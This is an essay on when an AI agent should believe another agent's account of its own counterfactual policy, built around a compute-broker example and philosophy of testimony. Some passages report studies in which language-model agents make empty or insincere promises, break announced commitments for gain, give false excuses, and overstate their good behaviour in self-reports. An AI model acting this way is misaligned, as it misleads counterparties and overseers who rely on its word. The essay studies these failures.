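# When an AI agent should trust another agent's account of what it would do

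## What it means to report what one would do

A policy report is an agent's statement of what it would do, or would have done, in a situation that has not arisen. A landlord makes one when he tells a tenant that he would give three months' notice before selling the flat. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, now make such statements to one another. A trade-press article, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market among the AI company's employees, 69 agents made 186 deals over real goods, negotiating in ordinary language without human intervention. Such bargaining often depends on what the other side would do if circumstances changed, and the agent that hears the answer may have no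 way to check it.

A broker agent sells blocks of computing capacity for the owner of a data centre. A buyer agent, working for another company, needs a block for Thursday night and can reserve one now. Before reserving, it asks what the broker would do if someone offered more money on Wednesday. The broker answers, "If a higher bid arrived after you reserved this capacity, I would still honour your reservation." The buyer cannot read the broker's instructions or see the other bids, and the two have never dealt with each other. If the buyer believes the broker, it reserves the block and stops looking, and it may then reach Thursday evening with no capacity and little time to find any if the broker accepts a higher bid after all. The broker is the speaker in this exchange, and the buyer is the hearer.

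### Policies and the parts of them that never run

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The broker's policy may be written in code or in the operator's standing instructions to the model, but much of it is probably unwritten, because training also gives a model tendencies that nobody specified. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the policy may determine only how often the broker takes each action. Facing the same bid, it might honour the reservation nineteen times in twenty and resell the block the other time.

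Game theory has an exact version of the idea. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, define a strategy as a function that assigns an action to every point in a game at which the player has to move, including points that play will never reach if the player follows the strategy. In one of their examples, player 1 opens with A or B, and B ends the game. After A, player 2 picks C or D, and D ends the game. After C, player 1 picks E or F. Player 1 has four strategies: AE, AF, BE and BF. BE and BF produce identical play because B ends the game, so no record of the game could show which of them player 1 had. They differ only in what player 1 would have done after A and C. This is part of player 1's counterfactual policy, the part of a policy that covers situations that have not arisen and may never arise.

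Osborne and Rubinstein point out that this is an odd thing to call a plan, since it includes instructions for situations that the plan itself rules out. On one interpretation they offer, those instructions are really the other players' beliefs about what the player would do. For an abstract player, they may be nothing more than that. An AI agent differs in that the model and its instructions exist, and someone with access could give a copy a higher bid and watch what it does. So there is usually a fact that makes the broker's sentence true or false, even though the buyer has no access to it.

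The buyer receives the broker's sentence as testimony, a statement that a speaker offers as true and that a hearer may believe on the speaker's word. Philosophers disagree about what else testimony requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes C. A. J. Coady's definition, which requires that the statement really be evidence for its content and that the speaker be competent to make it truly. By that definition, a broker with no insight into its own policy does not testify. Elizabeth Fricker's looser account puts no restriction on what the speaker knows. It fits the buyer's situation better, because the buyer still has to find out whether the broker is competent. Jennifer Lackey allows that a statement can be testimony for the hearer, whatever the speaker intended, if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey information. On her account,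 the buyer can ask whether to believe a language model without first settling whether language models have intentions.

A hearer can also lose its justification for believing a report when it learns something new. Philosophers call such a consideration a defeater, and John Pollock, in *Justification and Defeat*, separated rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the report is false. The buyer would have one if it obtained a log showing that the broker resold two reserved blocks last week after better bids came in. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the report is poor evidence, without being a reason to think it false. Matthew McGrath describes it as attacking the connection between a proposition and its ground, rather than the proposition itself. In Pollock's illustration, an object looks red under red lights, which make its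 appearance poor evidence that it is red but give no reason to think it is another colour. Similarly, the buyer would have an undercutting defeater if it learned that the broker's model gives every customer this assurance, whatever its instructions contain. The log would give the buyer reason to go elsewhere, whereas learning about the stock assurance would give it reason to look for other evidence, since the reservation may be safe.

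### One sentence, four readings

A speaker can use the same words to do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The broker's sentence can likewise be a forecast, a promise, a disclosure of a written rule, or a conditional offer, and what would make it false depends on which of these it is.

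If the broker's statement that it would hold the block is a forecast, it describes the broker's behaviour much as an outside engineer might. The forecast is false if the broker would resell the block on receiving a higher bid. If the broker's policy determines only how often it resells, one resale does not refute the forecast, though an unqualified "I would" overstates its certainty. A forecast creates no obligation, so a broker that says "I would probably drop you" and then does has forecast well and broken no promise.

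A promise does create an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on promises describes the puzzle that a speaker seems to create the obligation just by speaking, which David Hume compared to transubstantiation. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the structure into six parts: a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, within a time window, unless something releases the debtor. Here the broker owes the buyer Thursday's block even if a higher bid comes in, unless the buyer cancels.

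Strictly speaking, a promise is neither true nor false. The broker breaks its promise if it resells the block, and the promise is insincere if the broker already intended to resell when making it. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. They gave models 293 requests such as "remind me tomorrow". With no tools and no information about their own runtime, four small open-weight models either promised what they could not do or claimed to have done it in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, did so in 4.4%. The broker's promise is empty if the data centre's software passes every block to the highest bidder and the broker cannot stop it. It is also empty if the decision belongs to the owner and the broker cannot bind the owner. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, bases a theory of cooperation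 on the principle that an agent can promise only its own behaviour.

Unlike a forecast, a promise is also owed to someone. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that standing, rather than rank, should decide who can release an agent, so the buyer could release the broker but a rival bidder could not. Models do not reliably follow this rule. In scripted workplace chats, larger models and models that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone told them directly that they could, while smaller models kept promises even after the party they had promised released them. If the broker runs on one of the larger models, a rival may be able to persuade it to drop the reservation.

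The broker may instead be disclosing a rule, such as "my instructions require me to honour reservations". This is false if the instructions contain no such rule, or contain an exception that the broker left out, say for bids more than 50% higher. Tang and colleagues cite work in which agents accepted an instruction about process and broke it in the same turn, so the disclosure can be true even if a forecast that the broker will follow the rule is false. A disclosure can also be useful when the speaker has no self-knowledge. Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it correctly from the textbook, and argues that the pupils can come to know what their teacher does not believe. Similarly, another agent can learn the rule from a broker that recites it accurately, even if the broker has no insight into its own behaviour.

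The sentence may also be a move in the bargaining. The broker wants the buyer to reserve, and offers to protect the reservation as an inducement. A threat such as "if you don't reserve, I would sell to the next bidder" would serve the same purpose. Either statement is false if the speaker is bluffing and would not act on it when the time came. In a game described by Osborne and Rubinstein, one person proposes how to divide two apples, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the responder threatens to reject anything less than both apples. A proposer who believes the threat may as well offer both, since offering less would gain nothing. But if the proposer offered one apple each, the responder would have to choose between one apple and none, and would take the one. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out this threat because it requires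 each player's strategy to be a best response from every point in the game, including points that are never reached. The broker's offer has the same weakness. Once the buyer has reserved and stopped looking, a higher bid gives the broker a reason to resell, unless a penalty or its reputation gives it a stronger reason not to.

When the broker says what it "would" do, it could be making a promise or only a forecast. This ambiguity benefits the broker, which can gain the trust a promise would earn and later claim that it only made a forecast. The buyer can reduce the ambiguity by asking whether the broker is committing to deliver, and under what rule.

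### What sets these reports apart from "the shop is open"

In a stock philosophical example of testimony, a friend says that the ice cream shop is open, and the hearer can walk over and look. No one can directly observe what the broker would have done. If no higher bid comes, the buyer gets its block under either policy, just as BE and BF leave the same trace. A hundred honoured reservations are weak evidence if none attracted a better bid, and the buyer may never learn whether any did. Burgess holds that a conditional promise is not a promise until information about the condition passes along with it, and in this market the broker controls that information.

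The friend cannot open the shop by saying that it is open, but the broker can make its own report true by keeping the reservation on Wednesday, perhaps because it said it would. The broker can also make the report false, and so can its operator, who may rewrite the instructions or swap the model overnight. A report that was accurate and honest on Monday would then mislead the buyer.

The friend and the broker also have different motives. The friend gains little if the hearer believes the news about the shop, while the broker gains a customer. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) placed language-model agents in one-shot games with a round of public announcements before play. These were cheap talk, meaning messages that can be sent without penalty and bind nobody. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, readily broke their word for their own benefit. The researchers could list each opportunity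 to gain by deviating because the experiment specified every payoff, whereas a buyer in an open market has to guess what the broker stands to gain.

The hearer's reaction can determine whether the situation arises. If the buyer goes elsewhere, it makes no reservation that a higher bid could threaten. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several cities. In each city the store earns 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor enters and the store cooperates, and 0 if the competitor enters and the store fights. The store wants competitors to think it would fight. If they think so, they stay out and never learn whether they were right. Distrust can persist in the same way, because a buyer that never reserves doesn't get the evidence that might change its mind.

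### Not knowing one's policy and misstating it

Suppose a higher bid arrives and the broker resells the block, though neither its policy nor its powers have changed since it spoke. Either the broker did not know its own policy, or it knew and said something else. Neither explanation has to assume that the broker has an inner life. A speaker is ignorant if the information behind its report does not match the policy behind its behaviour, and insincere if it has better information but reports something different.

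An agent in Anthropic's market gave a mildly false account of itself for no obvious reason, explaining a late reply by saying that life had been busy with a move into a new place. The company suspects that the model was playing a human on the internet. Insincerity can be harder to spot, because an insincere statement may still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Sanford Goldberg's pair of cases in which Fred, usually reliable, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred uses the same words and manner both times, but in one case he knows it is true, and in the other he makes it up for reasons of his own and happens to be right.

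A gap between what an agent says it does and what it does is not enough to show what caused the gap. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models, ten times each, how they typically handle their own mistakes. The models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of answers, but the behaviour appeared in only 22.9% of observed cases. A model might give that answer because it has no better guess about itself, or because training has favoured answers that sound good. *AgentHabit* warns that the comparison does not establish a general bias towards desirable answers. People show similar gaps without necessarily lying. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews psychological studies in which people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas did not predict what they did in real ones.

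With enough measurements, we can tell a lack of self-knowledge from slanted reporting. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways and compared the answers with measured rates. The correlation was +0.04, where 0 means that the answers do not track the differences between situations and 1 means that they track them perfectly. The answers also understated harmful behaviour by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.19 to every answer would cancel the average understatement but would not change the correlation. A dishonest speaker would produce a slant like this, but so would an honest speaker with a flattering picture of itself.

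So the buyer has to test for both ignorance and insincerity. An honest broker with no self-knowledge would pass any test of honesty and still mislead the buyer, and a broker that knows its policy perfectly is well placed to lie about it. To test for ignorance, the buyer can compare the broker's earlier forecasts with what the broker then did, preferably in cases where the broker had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. To test for insincerity, the buyer has to work out what the broker gains from being believed, and whether the broker's answers change as that gain grows.

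The buyer starts with some level of trust in the broker, though philosophers dispute whether a hearer may believe a report by default or needs positive reasons first. The buyer then looks for signs that the broker does not know its own policy and, separately, for signs that the broker benefits from misstating it. If doubt remains, the buyer can ask for stronger evidence than the broker's word, such as the rule itself or a record of tests. It then decides how much to risk on the reservation. Whoever deploys the buyer should also test how well it judges reports, because a buyer that believes every broker, or none, gains nothing from the evidence it collects.

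## When people are entitled to believe what they are told

Suppose a landlord tells a prospective tenant that he would give three months' notice before selling the flat. They met an hour ago, and she knows nothing about him, good or bad. Reductionists hold that she needs some reason to think he is reliable before she believes him, while anti-reductionists hold that she needs none as long as nothing counts against him. C. A. J. Coady used both names in 1973, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, which compares testimony to inference on the reductionist view and to perception or memory on the anti-reductionist view. Philosophers worked out this dispute for human speakers and hearers, and whether it carries over to machines is a separate question.

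Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if (a) the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and (b) the hearer has no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true. Anti-reductionists drop (a). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation of their view, a hearer is justified if (b) holds. Suppose a neighbour warns the tenant that the landlord evicted the previous tenant without notice. The warning is a defeater, but it is itself defeated if she learns that the neighbour was thinking of a different building.

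The two sides also differ over how the tenant could defend her belief if someone challenged it. Fricker (1994), who attacks the default right in *Against Gullibility*, observes that for anti-reductionists "Someone told me so" is a complete defence. On their view, the tenant does not have to add that people mostly tell the truth. If her belief rested on that evidence about speakers, it would be an ordinary inference from experience, which is what reductionists ask for.

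### Hume's answer and Coady's objections

The classic demand for reasons to believe what we are told comes from Hume, in *Of Miracles*, a section of his first *Enquiry* (1748). Hume held that only experience can teach us that one thing goes with another, and that this applies equally to a report and the fact it describes. We believe witnesses because we have usually found that the facts match what they tell us, so our trust should depend on how often they have matched. If a hundred observations point one way and fifty the other, the result is doubtful, whereas a hundred against one gives fairly strong assurance. Hume also thought we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate, insist too violently, or have an interest in what they affirm, as a landlord does when he wants to let a flat.

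Coady reads Hume as a global reductionist, who thinks a hearer must first establish that testimony in general is reliable and can then apply that result to each speaker. The tenant would reason that the landlord said he would give notice, that most of what people say is true, and that the landlord would therefore probably give notice. Coady objects that nobody can establish the general premise. A hearer who checks Alice's report by asking Bill has to know that Bill is reliable, and if she asks Carly about Bill, she has the same problem with Carly. The checks either never end or lead back to Alice. The hearer could avoid this by inspecting the facts herself, but there are far too many of them. Coady points out, in a passage quoted in an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood.

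Coady also finds Hume's phrase "our experience" ambiguous between one person's experience and everyone's, a point O'Brien explains in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony*. When Hume writes that nobody has observed a resurrection "in any age or country", he must mean everyone's experience, and he could know about other people's only because they, or their books, told him. George Campbell made this objection to Hume in 1762. Relying on everyone's experience assumes that testimony is reliable, which is what Hume needs to prove, and one person's experience is too limited to prove it.

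O'Brien doubts that Hume held the view. In the earlier *Treatise*, Hume discusses readers who believe that Caesar died in the Senate House without assessing every copyist and printer in between. On O'Brien's reading, they may trust the historians until something raises their suspicion. Reports of miracles do raise suspicion, so Hume's demand for evidence about them need not extend to all testimony. Few philosophers now defend global reductionism. Fricker thinks its premise would be little help even if someone proved it. People describe their own taste in music far more accurately than they describe politics, and the average accuracy of all testimony is a poor guide to either.

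### This speaker, on this subject, now

Fricker, a local reductionist, wants the hearer to have evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement on this occasion. She divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A speaker is sincere if he believes what he knowingly asserts. He is competent about a statement if it would be true if he sincerely asserted it. It follows that if he makes a statement and is both sincere and competent about it, the statement is true.

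Fricker considers a weaker requirement, that the hearer know only that the speaker has not made this statement falsely. But suppose the tenant has already read a lease clause guaranteeing three months' notice. She may then know that the landlord's statement is true without knowing whether he is honest, and his word gives her no further reason to believe it. Fricker wants trustworthiness to be a fact about the speaker that the hearer can discover without first finding out whether the statement is true.

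A record of accurate statements is one way to discover that a speaker is trustworthy, but Fricker prefers an explanation of why the speaker said what he did. The tenant might conclude that the landlord has sold flats before and is describing his usual practice, or that two other applicants asked the same question and walked away when they disliked the answer. Fricker expects the tenant to monitor the landlord so that she would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any, but not to vet him as a security service would. Much of this monitoring is unconscious, and a hearer may be able to report only that she didn't like the look of the speaker.

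On Fricker's view, a hearer who is monitoring a speaker may assume he is sincere unless she notices signs of deceit. She may also assume he is competent on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as familiar objects in front of them or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects she needs specific knowledge of his abilities and circumstances. Fricker bases these defaults on what experience teaches about people, so her view is still reductionist.

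Small children are a standard counterexample to the view that people need reasons to trust a speaker. A three-year-old has not checked enough of her parents' statements to show that they are reliable, yet she seems to learn from them that there is milk in the fridge. Fricker accepts that children begin with simple trust, and requires reasons only in a later, mature phase. Jennifer Lackey cites experiments to argue that even young children can appreciate reasons for trusting a speaker, as Perrine notes in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*.

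Axel Gelfert argues against Fricker that nobody leaves the first phase for good. O'Brien gives the example of a beginner at wine tasting, who has to accept a critic's verdicts before she can judge the critic. She later uses the palate she developed this way to doubt a restaurant's praise of its claret. If adults are entitled to accept verdicts in this way, the default trust that Fricker reserved for children continues throughout life; otherwise, much of what adults learn in a new field is unjustified.

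Tim Kenyon defends the local reductionists by arguing that the setting supplies evidence even when the speaker is unknown. When a visitor asks a passer-by the way to a hotel, for example, the passer-by may look like a local and probably does not care where the visitor sleeps. The tenant is in a worse position than the visitor, because the landlord cares a good deal about whether she takes the flat.

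A more damaging objection comes from psychology. Fricker assumes that few people are expert liars, so that a liar's manner often gives him away. Michaelian (*In defence of gullibility*, 2010) draws on research into detecting deception and concludes that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Joseph Shieber argues similarly. Suppose, for example, that 90 of every 100 statements are true and the other ten are lies. A hearer who believes all of them is right 90% of the time. Another hearer, who watches for nervousness, rejects three of the lies but also 18 of the true statements. She believes 72 truths and seven lies, so about 91% of what she believes is true, which is only about one percentage point better than believing everything.

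Michaelian agrees with Fricker that hearers need reasons to believe what they are told, but disagrees that watching the speaker usually supplies them. He does not conclude that nobody learns from testimony, because research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory allows for a more moderate pessimism.

Dan Sperber replied to Michaelian in 2013 that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant, meaning that hearers can adjust their trust to a speaker's competence, motives and evidence. On this view, people tell the truth partly because they expect others to catch them if they don't. The trusting hearer in the example would then get her 90% because other hearers are cautious, and the figure would fall if everyone trusted speakers as she does.

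### The case for a default right

Anti-reductionists can argue by elimination. People learn a great deal from testimony, so if hearers generally cannot confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy, they must be entitled to trust without confirmation. Fricker reconstructs this argument but rejects the premise that hearers generally cannot confirm trustworthiness. Local reductionism is her account of how they do. Anti-reductionists therefore also need a positive case for the default right to trust, and they have two well-known ones.

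Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people naturally tend to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity, and to speak the truth themselves. Credulity is strongest in children and weakens as they encounter deceit. Telling the truth, Reid wrote, "requires no art or training", whereas lying does "violence to our nature". The two tendencies justify trust only together, because a tendency to believe would be harmful among habitual liars. As O'Brien explains, Reid thought that experience of a speaker's record could reduce trust in him but not create it.

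Reid thought God had fitted the two dispositions to each other. A secular anti-reductionist can credit nature instead and still use Reid's comparison between testimony and the senses. Nobody proves that eyesight is reliable before believing there is a table in the room, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove it without relying on eyesight or another unproven faculty. If we may trust our eyes until something goes wrong, perhaps we may trust speakers in the same way.

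Unlike eyes, speakers choose what to assert, which is one weakness of this comparison. The older Stanford entry answers that people can choose freely and still behave regularly, so testimony can still be reliable. That seems right about directions to a hotel, but it is less reassuring about the landlord, because people are likely to be least regularly truthful when they would gain by lying.

Tyler Burge tried to justify the default without relying on facts about how people happen to behave. He argued that a person may accept anything she understands that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. In his view, being intelligible is a sign that a statement comes from a rational source. Reason has the function of reaching truth, which it could not do if thinkers refused to rely on rational sources. So the hearer may rely on the source of an intelligible statement, other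 things being equal.

Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out Burge's argument in detail and raises three doubts about it. Insincerity is an obvious difficulty for any argument of this kind, because a landlord who lies to fill a flat may be reasoning well about how to fill it, and his statement will be as intelligible as an honest one. Fricker's case against a default right begins with the claim that false statements are common, at least on some subjects. If a significant share of assertions are false, she argues, the mere fact that someone has asserted something is not enough reason to believe it.

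### Gullibility and the alien's diary

A default right also seems to cover too much. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The reader has no reason to doubt or to trust the blogger, so by the anti-reductionist condition she may believe what she reads.

In Lackey's example, the hearer knows almost nothing about the speaker. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. It looks like a diary in English, and its first page says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens during their exploration of Earth. Sam believes this, and it is true. Lackey thinks his belief is irrational. For all he knows, aliens routinely deceive their readers, or their language resembles English but uses "not" to affirm things, or their diaries are what we would call science fiction. He has no evidence for any of these possibilities, so Lackey argues that he has no defeater.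 Anti-reductionists would therefore have to accept his belief.

Perrine replies that Sam does have a defeater. As an adult, Sam knows many ways testimony can fail, and he knows he has never dealt with an alien before. If a human had written the diary, Sam could dismiss Lackey's possibilities because experience has taught him that they hardly ever occur. He has no such experience of aliens, so he ought to doubt the source. In John Pollock's terms, this is an undercutting defeater, since it gives Sam no reason to think that the tigers went hungry.

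To show that he is not bringing back the demand for positive reasons under another name, Perrine changes the case so that Sam finds the book without seeing who dropped it. Sam takes it for a human diary, and Perrine holds that he can then learn from it that tigers ate some explorers, even though the same alien wrote it. This saves the anti-reductionist condition, but it is little help to an experienced hearer who knows she is facing a new kind of speaker. She should withhold belief, as Lackey recommended.

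Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson answer the charge of gullibility by arguing that a hearer may believe without positive reasons, but must be alert enough to notice defeaters if there are any. They also treat gullibility as relative to circumstances, so that a person is gullible in a given setting if she tends to form many unreliable beliefs from testimony there. A trusting habit might be harmless in a village where everyone knows everyone, but make the same person gullible in a market full of swindlers.

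Fricker had already argued in 1994 that this requirement leaves little of the default right. If a hearer must constantly watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, she is already assessing him, and her trust is just the result of finding nothing wrong. Fricker accepts a default of that kind for sincerity and for everyday subjects, so she and a watchful anti-reductionist would treat a stranger who tells them the time in much the same way. They disagree about subjects on which people often make mistakes. On those subjects, the anti-reductionist may believe a speaker if she notices no warning signs, while Fricker's hearer must first learn something about his abilities.

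John Greco proposes that different exchanges call for different rules about when to believe a speaker. *On testimonial knowledge and its functions* (Croce, 2022) discusses Greco's four examples. A police investigator questions a witness who may be uncooperative, and a job applicant tells a recruiter about relevant experience. A teacher tells her class that France is in Europe, and a parent tells a small child that there is milk in the fridge. Greco thinks the investigator and the recruiter act as gatekeepers who decide whether new information enters a community, so they need evidence. The teacher and the parent distribute information the community already has, so the children may simply believe them.

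Croce objects that these verdicts depend on where one draws the boundary of the community. The applicant's former colleagues already know where she worked, so if the community includes them, she too is only distributing information. Wherever the boundary is drawn, the witness and the applicant may gain from a false answer, whereas the teacher and the parent have little to gain. By that measure, the tenant should treat the landlord as the recruiter treats the applicant.

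### A burden on both parties

Lackey rejects both camps. In *It Takes Two to Tango* and *Learning from Words* (2008), she argues that a hearer's justification depends on the speaker's reliability as well as the hearer's own reasons. *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition* (Palermos 2011) goes through the cases that led her to this view.

In one example, Max has ten years of evidence that Ethel is reliable. Distressed by a personal crisis that nobody knows about, Ethel tells him that someone has stolen her purse. She has no reason to think so, but by coincidence it is true. Max has excellent reasons for his true belief, but Ethel's report was unreliable, so he does not know that the purse is gone. A hearer's good reasons are therefore not enough for knowledge, even when the report is true.

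The absence of defeaters is not enough either. A hearer may have no reason for doubt and yet be listening to an incompetent speaker, or be unable to respond properly to warning signs. She may also be somewhere that most speakers are unreliable. In one case, a visitor asks for directions in a city where almost everyone deceives outsiders, and happens to pick the only reliable person there. Lackey denies that he gains knowledge, since almost anyone else he asked would have misled him.

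Her view therefore has six necessary conditions. The hearer believes the statement on the basis of what the speaker said. The speaker's testimony is reliable, the hearer is a properly working recipient of testimony, and the environment is suitable for receiving reliable reports. The hearer also has no undefeated defeater and has appropriate positive reasons for accepting the testimony.

Because the belief's justification also depends on the speaker, the listener's positive reasons need only make acceptance "rational, or at least, not irrational". Lackey describes reasons that come from the context, the type of report and the type of speaker. A listener may trust an astronomy lecture more readily than an astrology lecture, a stranger's report of the time more than a parent's account of a child's achievements, and directions from a local more than directions from a tourist. She can make these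 judgements without knowing the individual speaker. The tenant can judge the landlord's assurance in the same way, but this may not give her reason to trust it, since she has probably heard other assurances from people with something to let or sell.

A hearer cannot check some of Lackey's conditions. The visitor does not know what sort of city he is in, and Max could not have known about Ethel's crisis. The account is therefore more useful for explaining why a belief fell short of knowledge than for deciding beforehand whom to believe. Critics also suspect that hybrid views face some of the objections they were meant to avoid.

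### When speakers talk about themselves

The landlord is speaking about himself, and people seem to have a special standing on that subject, which philosophers call first-person authority. If he says that he has a headache, or that he intends to keep the flat for years, the tenant would need an unusual reason to contradict him. The way people form intentions partly explains this standing, since they usually make up their minds and can then report what they decided, without having to watch themselves to find out. Fricker's everyday subjects include personal facts such as the speaker's name, workplace and tastes, and she allows a hearer to assume that a sincere speaker is right about them.

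That assumption does not cover everything a person might say about himself. The landlord may know exactly what he intends today and still be wrong about what he would do if a buyer offered a large sum for the flat on condition that it was empty within a month. Fricker warns that even a generally trustworthy person may be unreliable about a matter in which he is emotionally involved. First-person authority is also no evidence of sincerity, and the tenant cannot inspect the landlord's intention to check whether he is lying about it. She may presume that he knows what he intends, but she should look hard at whether he is reporting it honestly, and when he forecasts what he would do, she has to question his self-knowledge too.

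Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman hold an assurance view, on which a speaker who tells someone something offers her more than evidence. He guarantees that it is true, and this guarantee supplies at least part of her justification for believing it. Hinchman defines telling by the intentions that the hearer recognises in the speaker. The speaker intends her to gain a reason for belief, to recognise that intention, and to gain the reason directly by recognising it. Defenders of the view argue that such a guarantee cannot be evidence, because it has to be given intentionally, while a fingerprint shows that someone was in a room whether or not he meant to leave it.

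Lackey objects with the example of an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The friend has assured only you, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about the friend and judge speakers equally well, it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than hers. Another objection is that telling, as Hinchman defines it, requires thoughts about other people's thoughts about one's own thoughts. Children usually can't think this way until they are five or six, though they learn from their parents well before that.

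It does matter whom a promise is addressed to, because a promise is owed to someone. If a landlord promises his tenant three months' notice and a neighbour overhears, only the tenant has a claim on him. The promise may also make him more likely to give notice, but that gives the neighbour as much reason to expect it as the tenant. So the promise does not obviously give the tenant better grounds for predicting what he will do.

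Paul Faulkner tries to connect the claim with the grounds. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) describes his distinction between two kinds of trust. In predictive trust, a hearer depends on a speaker and predicts that he will do what she needs, much as she might rely on a thermometer. In affective trust, she expects her dependence to motivate him to do it, and thinks that it ought to. Social norms support this expectation, because a speaker who betrays it can lose his credibility and whatever depends on it. Faulkner argues that this gives a trusting hearer some reason to think the testimony is true. The strength of that reason must depend on what the speaker stands to lose. A landlord with thirty flats in the same town has a reputation to protect, whereas one selling his only flat to emigrate has much less to fear.

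Berislav Marušić goes further in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) and asks whether someone may believe a promise against the evidence. He considers people who promise or resolve to do something despite evidence that they may well not do it, such as staying faithful for life or giving up smoking. They seem to ignore the evidence if they believe they will succeed, and to be insincere if they promise while believing they may well fail. Marušić answers that when something is up to us, we can decide what to do instead of predicting it, and that decisions and predictions are rational for different reasons. A smoker for whom it is important to quit may therefore rationally believe that she will, even though the evidence is against her.

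This argument fits the person who makes the promise better than the person who hears it. The landlord decides whether to give notice, and the tenant cannot decide it for him. She might share his point of view by trusting him in Faulkner's affective sense, and there is something cold about a friend who answers a promise to quit smoking with relapse statistics. But the tenant has to decide whether to turn down another flat, so she needs to know how likely he is to give notice. Hume's rule that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence" suits her better. She can accept the promise and hold the landlord to it, and still keep some money aside in case he breaks it.

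## Choosing a starting level of trust for an AI speaker

Philosophers writing about testimony had people in mind, and some of their arguments rely on facts about people, such as most people's discomfort with lying. The buyer agent, however, is listening to a program. How much evidence the buyer needs to accept or reject the broker's assurance depends on how much it trusts the broker at the start. Whoever trains or deploys the buyer largely chooses this starting level, and every copy uses it, so a bad choice can do damage in thousands of conversations.

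### Can a machine testify?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot testify. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action that creates commitments for the speaker. A person who asserts that a pipe is copper has to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and offer reasons if someone objects. Other people can criticise a careless speaker or stop listening. Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that, if this is right, machines cannot assert anything either, and their outputs justify a belief only where at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

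Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener who knows the parrot can infer that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can infer from a photocell's signal that light has reached it. But the listener is relying on a correlation, and the parrot has not described anything. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs work the same way. Someone who has watched a machine for long enough may rely on it, and may vouch for it to others if their peers consider them a good judge. The person who vouches for the machine is responsible for its mistakes and can't shift the blame to it.

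When two machines talk to each other, the broker cannot be held responsible for what it says, nor the buyer for believing it. Any justification for the buyer's trust has to come from the people behind them: the data centre's owner, who may vouch for the broker, and the people at the buyer's company, who are responsible for relying on it. A ratings agent could recommend the broker, and an audit agent could recommend the ratings agent, but a person would still have to vouch for the last agent in the chain.

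The buyer should still listen to the broker, since a reliable parrot is useful to anyone looking for red things. But the broker's statement is worth only as much as the record or the person behind it. An unknown broker has no record, so unless someone vouches for it, the buyer starts with no basis for trusting it. Sparrow and Flenady also doubt that a chatbot has the concept of red, because it can state that red things are not green but cannot stop at a red light. The broker is a harder case for them because it can act on its words or against them, by holding the block or reselling it. On their view, it still cannot bear the blame if it resells.

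Other philosophers are more willing to speak of AI testimony. Freiman proposed calling AI statements "quasi-testimony", a category between a person's word and an instrument's reading. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony and argues that this middle category is unnecessary. If an AI can testify, the dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists applies to the buyer's case, and the buyer could be justified in believing the broker by default.

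*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, instead recommends treating AIs as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. It draws on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, in which a model can be useful even though it differs from the real thing. A physicist can treat gas molecules as billiard balls without supposing that they are coloured. Similarly, the buyer can ask whether the broker knows what it would do and whether it gains by lying, and ignore whether it looks nervous. When the hearer is also a machine, the analogy is imperfect for the hearer too, since no human can ask a thousand questions in a minute.

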